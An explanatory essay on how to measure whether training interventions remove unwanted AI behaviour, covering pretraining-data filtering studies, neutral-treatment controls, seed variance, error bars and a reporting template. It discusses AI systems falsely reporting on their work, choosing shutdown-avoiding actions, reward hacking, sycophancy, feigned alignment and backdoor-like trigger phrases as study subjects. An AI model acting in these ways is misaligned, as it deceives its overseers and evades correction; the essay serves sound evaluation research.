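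Most editing studies repeat a step that takes less compute than training. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) edits models so that they stay honest when instructed to lie. Averaged over five open models, the edited versions answered honestly 85.0% of the time on one benchmark and 79.3% on another, compared with 78.3% and 74.5% for steering at a single layer. The study runs its main comparison with three seeds, but the seeds only affect how the models sample their answers. The five models come from different developers, so the edit is not specific to one of them, but it is unknown how often it would fail on retrained copies of the same model.

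## Experiments that filter pretraining data

Unlearning and editing are meant to make a finished model resemble a retrained one. With filtering, the company deletes the dishonest conversations before training, so the new assistant is itself a retrained reference and nobody has to measure how closely it resembles one. It also cannot retain anything from those conversations in hidden form, because it was never trained on them.

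A filter can miss passages, so the assistant may still differ from a reference model trained without any examples of the behaviour. It is harder to establish that the filter made a difference, because the company has to know what the recipe produces without it, and pretraining costs so much that researchers usually train each version only once.

### One model with the filter and one without

Let b_F be the rate of unwanted behaviour in one filtered model, and b_U the rate in one unfiltered model. Then

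b_F − b_U = Δ + e_F − e_U

Δ is the filter's effect, the difference between the average rates of many filtered and many unfiltered runs. e_F and e_U are the chance differences between each model and the average for its group. If runs vary with standard deviation σ in both groups, chance adds a typical error of √2 × σ to the measured effect. Training n models of each kind divides this error by √n. It also lets researchers estimate σ, which they cannot do with one model of each kind.

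Training the filtered and unfiltered models with the same seed helps little, because even Chang and colleagues' reruns on identical data drifted far from the original run. A filtering study is therefore an unpaired comparison.

In the company's experiment, 50% of the original runs and 20% of the runs without the dishonest conversations were bad. A company that trained one assistant of each kind would have a 40% chance (0.5 × 0.8) of seeing the rate fall from 30% to 1%. If the filter did nothing, and half of the runs were bad either way, the chance would still be 25%.

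### Hazardous biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering pretraining data can keep hazardous biology knowledge out of a model. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which were richer in scientific and instructional text. Their strict filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, which removed roughly 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder filter passed these documents to a small classifier and kept the ones it classified as harmless. The researchers replaced the deleted text, so every model trained on the same amount.

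The test of knowledge is a public set of biology questions that researchers use as a safer stand-in for dangerous information. The model either chooses among four listed answers or rates each answer separately without seeing the others. Guessing scores 25% in both formats. The last column of the table gives results on an unrelated test, in which the model predicts the final word of a passage.

| Filter in main stage | Filter in last stage | Biology, listed answers | Biology, separate answers | Final word |
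|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 47.1% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 47.3% |
| Strict | Mild | 34.0% | 26.8% | 54.1% |
| Mild | Mild | 35.3% | 25.7% | 51.8% |
| Mild | Strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 48.9% |

When the test didn't show the answer choices, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their ignorance withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the relevant biology text, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards in the comparison withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid those safeguards but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, as one would expect of models that lack the facts but can understand text.

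O'Brien and colleagues list one model for each filter setting, and their error bars come from repeating the attacks on that model. They also list one main-stage checkpoint per filter, so the four filtered models in the table seem to come from two main runs, each finished in two ways. Even so, the biology result is hard to attribute to chance, because the filtered models averaged between 29.9% and 31.0% across the two formats, while the unfiltered model averaged 39.7%.

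The final-word scores are much harder to interpret. The two models that had the strict filter in the main stage differ by almost 7 points, and there is no obvious reason the biology filter in the last stage should affect how well a model completes stories. The paper also gives the unfiltered baseline's score as 51.9% in a separate comparison, rather than 47.1%. All five models averaged between 55.5% and 57.9% across four general tests, so a large loss of general ability is unlikely, and smaller losses or gains could easily be due to chance.

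### Text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used models of the same size to study a tendency instead of a body of knowledge. They suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from training on fiction and safety research about AI systems that misbehave. Their filter removed documents about AI, and documents that portray other intelligent non-human characters negatively. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. They also trained two models on unfiltered data with about 1% synthetic documents added. These documents describe AIs acting well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

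The test has 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. The misaligned action always benefits the AI in some way, for example by avoiding a shutdown. The synthetic documents cover situations from the questions based on articles, but not from those based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. All four models had identical post-training.

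| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
| Unfiltered, with bad examples | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
| Unfiltered, with good examples | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |

Tice and colleagues report standard errors of about 1 to 2 points for these rates, calculated from eight versions of the prompt (four wordings, each with both orders of the answers). These errors measure how much a rate depends on the phrasing of the question, but not how much it would change if they trained the model again. Training each model took about 20,000 chip-hours, or around $35,000, and they say they could not afford several seeds.

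In defence of single runs, they cite evidence that language model training is stable across seeds, including work by van der Wal and colleagues. But that work did not measure alignment. Alignment may vary more across seeds than accuracy does, as stereotyping did in D'Amour and colleagues' BERT models.

The second study's unfiltered model comes from the unfiltered main run in "Deep Ignorance", with a new last stage of training, so both studies measure their filters against the same untreated run. If that run was unusual, the error would affect both studies, and the second would not correct the first.

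The evidence for adding documents is stronger than the evidence for filtering, because some of the models share a checkpoint. Tice and colleagues trained the finished unfiltered model on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic. Its misaligned choices on the article questions fell from 44.7% to 0.9% with good examples and rose to 73.5% with bad ones. Differences between pretraining runs cannot explain this gap, since both models came from the same run. A filter applied from the start of pretraining doesn't allow this comparison.

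One result in the table may come from an odd run. The model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining was less misaligned after post-training than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But this model's misalignment rate had already dropped sharply at the start of its last pretraining stage, while it was still being trained on bad examples, and the researchers could not explain the drop. When they added the bad examples only late in pretraining, the rate after post-training was about 45%, well above the unfiltered model's. A second run with bad examples throughout would help show whether the benefit is real.

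Further training on about 730 million tokens of harmless coding and multiple-choice material left the models' rates roughly the same as after post-training. But narrow fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice made all four models broadly misaligned, including the one with good examples.

### Medical text, token by token

Deleting whole documents discards harmless text and misses short unwanted passages in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving neighbouring subjects such as biology. A small classifier labelled every token in the training data as medical or not. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced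 them.

They trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, replacing the medical tokens made the model so poor at predicting medical text that an unfiltered model could have matched it with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Restoring medical ability by fine-tuning took about 13 times as many tokens as it did for a model treated with RMU, a leading unlearning method.

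Rathi and Radford plot one model for each combination of size and filter, so they too seem to have pretrained each version once. In a later experiment, they used three seeds to train the largest models to refuse medical questions. After this training, the model with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, while the model with filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Because the three seeds vary only the refusal training, the poor result for document filtering could be a peculiarity of the one pretrained model they used.

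### When one run is enough

A single run per condition is enough only if the effect is large compared with the variation between runs. None of these studies measured that variation, but Chang and colleagues' refusal experiments give a rough idea of it. In those experiments, comparing one model per recipe put 23.4% of pairs in the wrong order. The typical error for a single model was 3.44 points, so two models would typically differ by √2 × 3.44, or about 4.9 points, by chance alone.

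If misaligned choices vary about as much as refusals, the 35.5-point effect of adding good examples throughout pretraining is about seven times the typical chance difference. The filter's effect on the base model, 13.8 points, is almost three times the typical chance difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is uncertain. After post-training, the filtered and unfiltered models differed by 4.1 points, less than chance would typically produce. The gap reached up to 9.6 points when Tice and colleagues changed the system prompt, but they tested the same two models with every prompt.

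The yardstick comes from smaller models and a different behaviour, so these ratios are only approximate. Using them also assumes that runs cluster around an average. If a habit appears in some runs but not others, as with the coding assistant, even a 29-point fall can be due to chance. A large effect is therefore more convincing for a quantity known to vary smoothly, such as accuracy on a broad set of factual questions, than for such a habit.

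A dose-response pattern can partly make up for a lack of repeated training runs. Suppose researchers train several models, removing more of the unwanted data each time, and the behaviour declines at every step. If the filter had no effect, k separate runs would fall in the predicted order with probability 1/k!, which is 1 in 24 for four runs and 1 in 720 for six. Rathi and Radford varied the dose by removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens, adding errors to the classifier's labels, and starting the filtering at different points in training. More errors and later starts made the filter less effective, and starting 40% of the way through made it about ten times weaker.

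Agreement across model sizes is useful for the same reason. If a filter did nothing, a filtered model would be worse at medical text than an unfiltered one about half of the time, and it would be worse at all six sizes only once in 64 attempts. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models had consistently higher losses on medical text, and that the gap grew with size. This is good evidence that the filter works on average. The 1/7,000 figure is less certain because it describes one pair of models at one size.

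Neither pattern helps interpret a difference of a few points in a single comparison. Tice and colleagues also gave good examples to models trained on filtered data, at three different stages of training. Compared with unfiltered models given the same examples, filtering lowered misaligned choices by 5 points in one case and about 4 in another, and raised them by 2 in the third. These results don't show whether filtering adds anything once a model has been given good examples.

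### Controls for the side effects of filtering

Repeating the runs would show that a filter has a real effect, but not why, because a filter does more than remove the unwanted material. It also leaves less text to train on, or text that is repeated more often, and may remove much of a harmless subject.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, encountered a version of this problem with fine-tuning data. They built a system that predicts whether training on a dataset will make a model misbehave more often, and used its signals to flag suspect examples in UltraChat, a public collection of conversations. Models fine-tuned without the flagged examples were usually less misaligned on multiple-choice questions than models fine-tuned on all the data, but an audit of open-ended conversations found little advantage.

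A smaller dataset alone could produce a gain like this, since a model trained on fewer examples may change less from its starting point. Researchers can test for this by training a control model on the same dataset with an equal number of examples deleted at random. Apart from chance variation between runs, any advantage of the filtered model over this control comes from which examples the filter removed.

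Several random deletions are better than one. Three models, each trained without a different random half of the data, would show the effect of having less data, and the spread among them would give a first estimate of how much runs vary. This is expensive for pretraining, but the same runs would provide both measurements.

Random deletion does not control for subject matter. A biology filter removes a lot of ordinary science along with the hazardous parts, while a random sample of the web contains little of either. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed text with documents that contained the listed terms but that the classifier had judged harmless, which kept the share of scientific text similar. Tice and colleagues instead repeated other retained documents, so their filtered model was trained on much less text about AI of any kind. Its answers to personality questions were closer to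 random, and Tice and colleagues think it may simply not have learned well how an AI system is supposed to behave.

Filtering can also remove text that gives a model practice with the test format. To check for this, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples, after removing any that mentioned the listed biology terms. Both models gained about 2 points on the biology questions and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap.

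Chen and colleagues used another control to decide which misbehaviour the data caused. They fine-tuned each model on harmless questions and answers about subjects such as astronomy and music theory. They counted a failure only if its rate rose significantly, and by more than the model typically drifts after this harmless training. Schreiber and Goldstein's secure-code copies serve the same purpose, and developers could apply the same rule to claims that an intervention removed a behaviour.

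### Knowledge and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues note that their success in filtering biology data seems to conflict with earlier studies of toxic text. In those studies, models trained on filtered data and then given safety training were sometimes easier to break than models that had seen the toxic material. O'Brien and colleagues attacked some of the earlier models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

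The results on text about AI fit this only in part. Good examples worked far better than filtering, but filtering did lower the rate of misaligned choices before post-training. Rathi and Radford, however, expect their results to extend to filters aimed at misalignment. They also suggest why refusal training worked so well on their filtered models. To refuse medical questions, a model without medical knowledge only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, whereas recognising toxicity means judging how someone uses familiar words.

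A simple explanation for the contrast between knowledge and tendencies is that tendencies have more sources, so a filter misses more of them. Another is that a model without the relevant knowledge will guess, as it would about a virus it has never read about, but filtering out text about a behaviour has no such natural result. A model that has never read about AI systems facing shutdown still has to do something when it faces shutdown, and whatever else it has read will determine what it does.

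Tendencies may also vary more between retrained models than knowledge does, though this is only a hypothesis. Training data may determine whether a model knows a fact, because a wrong prediction raises the loss wherever the fact appears. The same data may not determine how the model acts in situations they rarely describe, and removing those few descriptions could make its behaviour vary even more between runs. Filtered runs would then have similar knowledge but widely different tendencies. Studies with one run per condition would tend to find consistent effects on knowledge and contradictory effects on tendencies, even if filters changed both equally on average.

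Stereotypes and refusals varied between runs with similar accuracy, which supports the hypothesis. Other results count against it. Tice and colleagues' six base models with good examples all chose the misaligned action less than 10% of the time on the article questions, so the right data can make a tendency quite consistent. Knowledge can also vary between runs, as it did between Yang and Yeung's retrained references.

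Researchers could test the hypothesis by training several filtered and several unfiltered models and measuring a body of knowledge and a tendency in each. If multiplicity is the explanation, the tendency will vary more between runs than the knowledge, but the filter's average effect on the tendency will be clear once there are enough runs. If the filter misses too many sources of the tendency, the average effect will stay small however many models they train.

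## Choosing a baseline for an alignment evaluation

To claim that a filter changed a tendency, researchers need several filtered and several unfiltered models. Many other claims need less, and some need a different comparison. To choose a baseline, developers can first name the estimand, the exact quantity they want to measure. When the coding assistant's false-report rate falls from 30% to 1%, the company might want to know how much this checkpoint changed, how much of the change the honesty examples caused, or how often the same training would work again.

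| Baseline | Claim it suits | Estimand | Extra cost | Claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same checkpoint before treatment | This model does it less | Change in one model's rate on prompts of the tested kind | One more round of testing | The content of the treatment caused the change |
| Same checkpoint after a neutral treatment of equal size | The honesty examples did this, not further training in general | Difference between two treatments of one checkpoint | At least one more fine-tuning run | The treatment works on other checkpoints |
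| Treated and untreated runs from several shared checkpoints | The method usually works | Average effect, and share of runs still affected | Several runs of the original recipe, with a treatment for each | Treated models resemble models that never learned the behaviour |
| Several runs retrained without the data | Treated models resemble models that never saw the data | Distance between two distributions of models | Several full training runs | The behaviour is gone |
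| Worst case over equally good models | No comparably good model does this | Highest rate in the Rashomon set | An open-ended search | How often the recipe produces a bad model |

A baseline that takes more compute doesn't replace one that takes less. For example, retraining ten assistants would not show whether the released one makes false reports. For a data filter, the baseline is several training runs on the full data, preferably with control runs that remove data at random.

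### A neutral treatment of equal size

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on honesty examples and its rate of false reports falls from 30% to 1%. Comparing the rates before and after doesn't separate the effect of the honesty examples from the effect of further training in general. To separate them, the company could take a second copy of the model from before this fine-tuning and train it on the same number of ordinary programming conversations. If this copy makes false reports 12% of the time, further training of any similar kind would account for 18 of the 29 points, and the honesty examples for only 11. If the copy's rate instead rose to 40%, the honesty examples would have lowered the rate by 39 points, more than the company thought.

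Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found both patterns. They studied hints such as "I believe the answer is B", which often sway language models even when the hint is wrong. One remedy trains a model to answer a question with a hint the same way it answered without one. As a control, they trained on the same answers but left the hints out of the questions. In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the control achieved two thirds of the remedy's reduction in following wrong hints. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the control made the model follow wrong hints more.

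Durability tests need this control too. Gupta and colleagues trained their treated models for another 125 steps on harmless instructions, and the Gemma models lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement. The same training also made the untreated model follow hints more, so not all of this loss can be attributed to suppression wearing off. Once they subtracted that increase, the remaining relapse in Gemma was too small to distinguish from variation between seeds.

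The right neutral baseline depends on which part of the treatment the developer wants to credit. To test whether small code models learn from the content of error reports, *Form, Not Content?* (2026) trains a placebo model on reports paired with the wrong tasks. For reinforcement learning, developers can train a baseline model with random rewards. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used reinforcement learning to reduce the share of answers in the wrong format from 24% to 2.5%, but random rewards produced no such improvement.

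When an intervention changes directions in a network's activations, a developer can use changes to the same number of random directions as a baseline. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned a model on bad advice while blocking a few directions that seemed to represent a reckless character. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but only to 27.5% when Nadaf blocked the same number of random directions. The chosen directions may carry more of the network's activity than the random ones, however, so blocking them may have been a larger change.

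Sometimes the supposedly neutral data also fix the problem. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a small number of correct answers can suppress emergent misalignment, even on a different subject from the bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues likewise got consistent results when they replaced their helpful and harmless conversations with Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. A company that saw this would still have a useful remedy, but it should credit further training on good examples rather than honesty examples in particular.

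The control can also matter much more for one measure than for another. Nadaf fine-tuned a model on four kinds of bad advice and measured the change in log-probability of a set of ready-made misaligned answers. It rose by 128 nats on average, but a matched mixture of harmless data raised it by 115, so most of the change was not due to the advice being bad. Yet when the models wrote their own answers, 26.9% were misaligned after the bad data and only 1.0% after the harmless data.

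A control result from one model may not apply to another. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* pairs nearly every harmful dataset with a harmless version that has the same prompts and format. The harmless versions generally had little effect, raising misbehaviour scores by at most 0.09, but secure code raised one Ministral model's score by 0.275. Fine-tuning on any code may affect that model unusually strongly. The increase could also be due to chance, because the study used only one seed per combination.

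### Several starting checkpoints

Repeating both treatments from several starting checkpoints shows whether a method works more generally. Researchers then have to decide what to do with models that never had the behaviour. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) first fine-tunes models to misbehave, excludes those that don't learn to, and reports how often later training reduces the misbehaviour in the rest. Two of its methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, in about 80% of runs. Sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, so training increased it more often than it reduced it.

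Such exclusions change the result. The company's fine-tuning worked on four of the five assistants that had the habit (80%), and one in ten of all its assistants ended up bad. A reader can't convert one figure into the other without knowing how many assistants the company left out.

### Noise floors and error bars

The noise floor is how much two models can be expected to differ from retraining alone. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured it only after spending weeks comparing training data for Greek reasoning. They fine-tuned a model with 36 billion parameters three times, changing only the seed, and the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured in single runs, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

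Their test had 1,000 questions, and the usual error bar of ±3.4 points covers only the variation from the choice of questions. They describe the spread from training as roughly twice as large. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, its standard error is about 1.7 points, compared with a standard deviation of 4.4 points between seeds, so training contributed more than six times as much variance as the choice of questions. This ratio is very uncertain because there were only three runs, and the true standard deviation between seeds could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

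Error bars over prompts miss this variation because of how researchers calculate them. They redraw the test prompts many times and see how much the score changes, but the models stay the same throughout. For n training runs that all answer the same m prompts, the variance of the average score is roughly

Var = σ_run² / n + σ_prompt² / m

where σ_run is the standard deviation between runs and σ_prompt the standard deviation between prompts. Redrawing prompts estimates only the second term. With the figures from the Greek study, one run and 1,000 prompts give a standard error of 4.7 points. Ten times as many prompts reduce it only to 4.4, while two more training runs reduce it to 3.1.

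*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) states that its intervals leave out variation between training seeds and reports every seed separately. Its main effect has the same sign in all 15 combinations of model and seed, so it does not depend on one lucky run.

Nadaf instead adds the missing variance between seeds to the variance from redrawing prompts. The study estimates the between-seed variance from all the training conditions that it ran more than once and applies this estimate to those it ran only once. The addition made almost no difference here, because the standard deviation between seeds was only 0.21 nats. The bad advice raised the misaligned answers' log-probability by 13.0 nats more than the harmless data did, with an interval of 8.5 to 17.5.

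Error bars can also be too narrow because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. One of Nadaf's tests collected 5,200 answers to only eight questions. Treating them as 5,200 independent observations would have made the result look far more precise than it was, so Nadaf calculates the uncertainty over distinct prompts.

A noise floor measured for one behaviour doesn't apply to others. In the Greek study, the three models' accuracy varied widely, and the share of answers in the wrong format ranged from 3% to 41%, but all three reasoned in Greek almost every time. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) repeated the last training stage of one model five times and found refusal rates of 13% to 16%. The standard deviation across runs was 1.1 points, while the choice of 100 test prompts alone would give a standard error of about 3.5, so adding prompts would have helped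 more than adding runs. But all five runs started from the same checkpoint, so they don't show how much variation earlier stages would add.

The noise floor also determines how many runs a comparison needs. To have a 90% chance of detecting an effect Δ at the 5% significance level, a developer needs about

n = 2 × ( (1.96 + 1.28) × σ_run / Δ )²

runs of each kind. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would have needed 11 runs of each kind to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and 40 for one of 3.2 points. They could afford neither. The same approach gives about 23 runs of each kind for the company's 11.6-point average fall, or about 16 pairs if it compares each assistant with itself before fine-tuning.

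### Rare bad runs

Averages are of little use if the danger is an occasional run that goes badly wrong. If a share p of all runs are bad, the probability that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all clean | 95% upper bound on the share of bad runs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
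| 59 | just below 5% |
| 299 | just below 1% |

When none of more than about 20 runs shows a behaviour, 3/n is a good approximation of the upper bound on its true rate. Kirouane and Petrocheilos apply this rule to test answers. None of 1,000 reasoning traces from an unmodified model was in Greek, so the true share is probably below 0.3%. A thousand answers thus give a tight bound on how one model behaves, but after only three clean training runs, the recipe could still fail more than half the time.

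To show that fewer than 5% of runs are bad, a developer needs 59 runs if none are bad and 93 if one is. Excluding the bad run afterwards as a technical accident would invalidate the result, unless the developer had set a rule for such exclusions in advance.

The calculation assumes that the test detects every bad run. If it detects only half of them, 59 clean results mean that fewer than 10% of runs are bad, rather than fewer than 5%. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent draws from the recipe, so 59 rounds of fine-tuning on one base model bound the failure rate for that base model only.

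### The case for testing only the released checkpoint

A developer might reply that customers use one particular model, so if it reports honestly, it doesn't matter to them that another seed would have produced a dishonest one. On this view, the company should spend its money on testing the assistant it will release in longer conversations, on harder tasks and in more languages, rather than on models that nobody will use.

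This is largely right for claims about that assistant. But developers keep training their models, so the tested checkpoint may soon be out of use. They also publish their methods as general remedies. A company that recommends its honesty examples for other assistants is making a claim about the training recipe, and its own assistant's score can't support that claim.

The recipe's reliability also affects how far to trust a single test. Suppose the test catches 90% of bad assistants and always passes clean ones. If the recipe produces a bad assistant one time in ten, an assistant that passes has about a 1.1% chance of being bad. If the recipe produces one half the time, that chance is about 9.1%. More training runs can therefore also provide evidence about the released model, at least when its own tests are imperfect.

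### What developers reported in 2026

In system cards, the reports that accompany major models, developers often compare a new model's alignment with that of earlier released models. Anthropic found a low level of misaligned behaviour in its Claude Mythos 5, similar to that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. It expected Claude Fable 5 to behave similarly because it uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5. That inference is much safer than assuming that a retrained copy of a model will behave like the original.

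An earlier release is a useful baseline for customers who want to know whether an upgrade is as safe as the model they already use. It is a poor baseline for judging a particular intervention, because the two models differ in many parts of their training recipes and also by chance.

OpenAI also tests for alignment before release. For GPT-6 Astra, it introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. In a September update, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. This warning concerns untested conditions, so it would apply even if OpenAI had trained the model many times.

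Anthropic's experience suggests that such conditions deserve attention. According to *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of its testing of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before letting staff use the model as an agent. The tests missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring. Later, in its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In both cases the new information came from observing models in more situations, not from retraining them.

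None of these statements compares a released model with a second run of its own recipe. Another unofficial summary, InstantWiki's *The Claude Fable*, mentions tests on snapshots taken throughout training. This is weak evidence of what Anthropic does, but such tests would be valuable because a behaviour can come and go. *Propensities Please* (2026), which trains models on invented documents to expose those that only pretend to be aligned, found that one model's behaviour fluctuated during training, and averaged its results over several runs. Snapshots from one run show such fluctuations, but they don't count as separate runs because they share the same initial weights and most of the same chance events.

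### The case for testing the worst case

Some would reject averages altogether for severe harms. If one model in a thousand would help someone build a biological weapon, a low average is not very reassuring. It is also hard for a developer to rule out such a model by testing, since a bound of one in a thousand takes 2,995 clean runs. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* describes the models in a Rashomon set as practically indistinguishable to whoever deploys them. If a developer's own criteria can't separate a safe model from a dangerous one, it seems reckless to rely on having picked the safe one.

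Almost any recipe fails this test, since a rare trigger phrase is enough to hide misbehaviour in an equally good model. The test is therefore little help to a developer choosing between recipes.

The worst case still matters if an attacker can alter the weights, but a developer can make it manageable by limiting the search, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they attacked their filtered models with a fixed amount of fine-tuning. The quantity to estimate is then the highest rate of the behaviour that an attacker can reach with a stated amount of data, computing power and access. Some recipes pass this test and others fail, so it can guide decisions, although it covers only the attacks that somebody tried.

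### When full retraining costs too much

Few developers can pretrain a large model even three times. Repeating post-training from one base model with different seeds is easier. This measures how the treatment's effect varies on that base model, which may be all a company needs if it will build its products on that model for the next year.

A baseline that varies only the post-training seed leaves out everything that a new pretraining run would change, including which wordings best get past a model's refusals. On one of the models that Chang and colleagues tested, when one wording beat another by 10 to 20 points, a new post-training seed reversed the order 2.2% of the time and a new pretraining run reversed it 25.3% of the time. A company that blocks the worst attack on its current model may find that a different attack works best after its next pretraining run.

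Repeating only post-training limits how precise an average can become. In Chang and colleagues' models, pretraining runs accounted for 32% of the variation in average non-refusal rates and post-training seeds for 19%. Repeating post-training on one base model can average out only the variation from post-training seeds, so about 63% of the chance variation (32/51) would remain however many times it was repeated. Three base models with one post-training run each would leave about 33%. These shares have wide intervals and may differ for other behaviours, but they suggest spreading a fixed number of runs over as many base models as possible.

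Developers can also use smaller models, which make it possible to repeat the whole recipe. They can reduce the number of training runs by estimating the noise from many conditions at once. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) did this in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* to check methods that predict how a model would change if its training data changed. They retrained twice on each subset of the data instead of five times, calculated the variance within each pair and averaged it over all the subsets. This matched the accuracy of the usual procedure with two to five times fewer training runs, on an image classifier and two small language models.

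Suppose a company trains small assistants on five versions of its data, twice each, and the false-report rates within the five pairs differ by 2, 4, 1, 3 and 6 points. The variance within a pair is half the squared difference, so the average variance is (4 + 16 + 1 + 9 + 36) / 10 = 6.6, and the standard deviation between runs is about 2.6 points. No single pair could have given a reliable estimate. The method assumes that runs vary about equally under all five versions. It is not suited to finding rare failures, because if one run in ten fails, both runs in a pair will succeed 81% of the time.

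Small models may also vary more or less than large ones, or lack the behaviour. A developer who relies on them should repeat at least one inexpensive stage on the large model and check whether the variation is similar. This would test the similarity only for the stages repeated, not for pretraining.

The company's remaining option is to narrow its claim, which it can do without running more experiments. It can write that "after fine-tuning, this assistant's false-report rate on short English programming requests fell from 30% to 1%". It could add that it trained only one assistant and does not know how often the method would work on others. This claim is less impressive than "we removed the behaviour", but the company's evidence fully supports it.

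### A reporting template

Five entries are enough for a reader to match a removal claim with its evidence. The most often neglected is probably the tolerance, the level or difference that the developer will accept. Without one, "no significant difference from the reference" may mean only that the study was too small to find a difference. Nadaf sets a range of negligible effects in advance and claims that an effect is negligible only if the whole 95% interval lies inside it. One result met this standard when Nadaf counted every test item separately, but not when related items counted as one prompt, so Nadaf makes only the weaker claim that the study detected no effect. For a claim that treated models resemble retrained ones, the noise between retrained models can serve as the tolerance.

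The last column uses the company's ten original assistants, each fine-tuned once.

| Entry | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The behaviour, the conditions, and whether the claim concerns one checkpoint or the recipe | Honesty fine-tuning reduces the share of assistants that make false reports on more than 2% of short English programming requests |
| Baseline | The models compared, and any neutral treatment | The same ten assistants before fine-tuning; no neutral treatment, so the effect may not be specific to the honesty examples |
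| Sources of chance varied | Each stage repeated with new random choices, and each stage held fixed | Original training and fine-tuning both varied; one fine-tuning seed per assistant; the same 1,000 prompts throughout |
| Number of runs | All runs, including failures and exclusions | Ten pairs, none excluded; five assistants above 2% before fine-tuning and one after |
| Tolerance | The level that counts as removal, set before testing | Removal requires a 95% upper bound below 5% on the share of bad runs; ten runs cannot meet this, so the company claims only a reduction |
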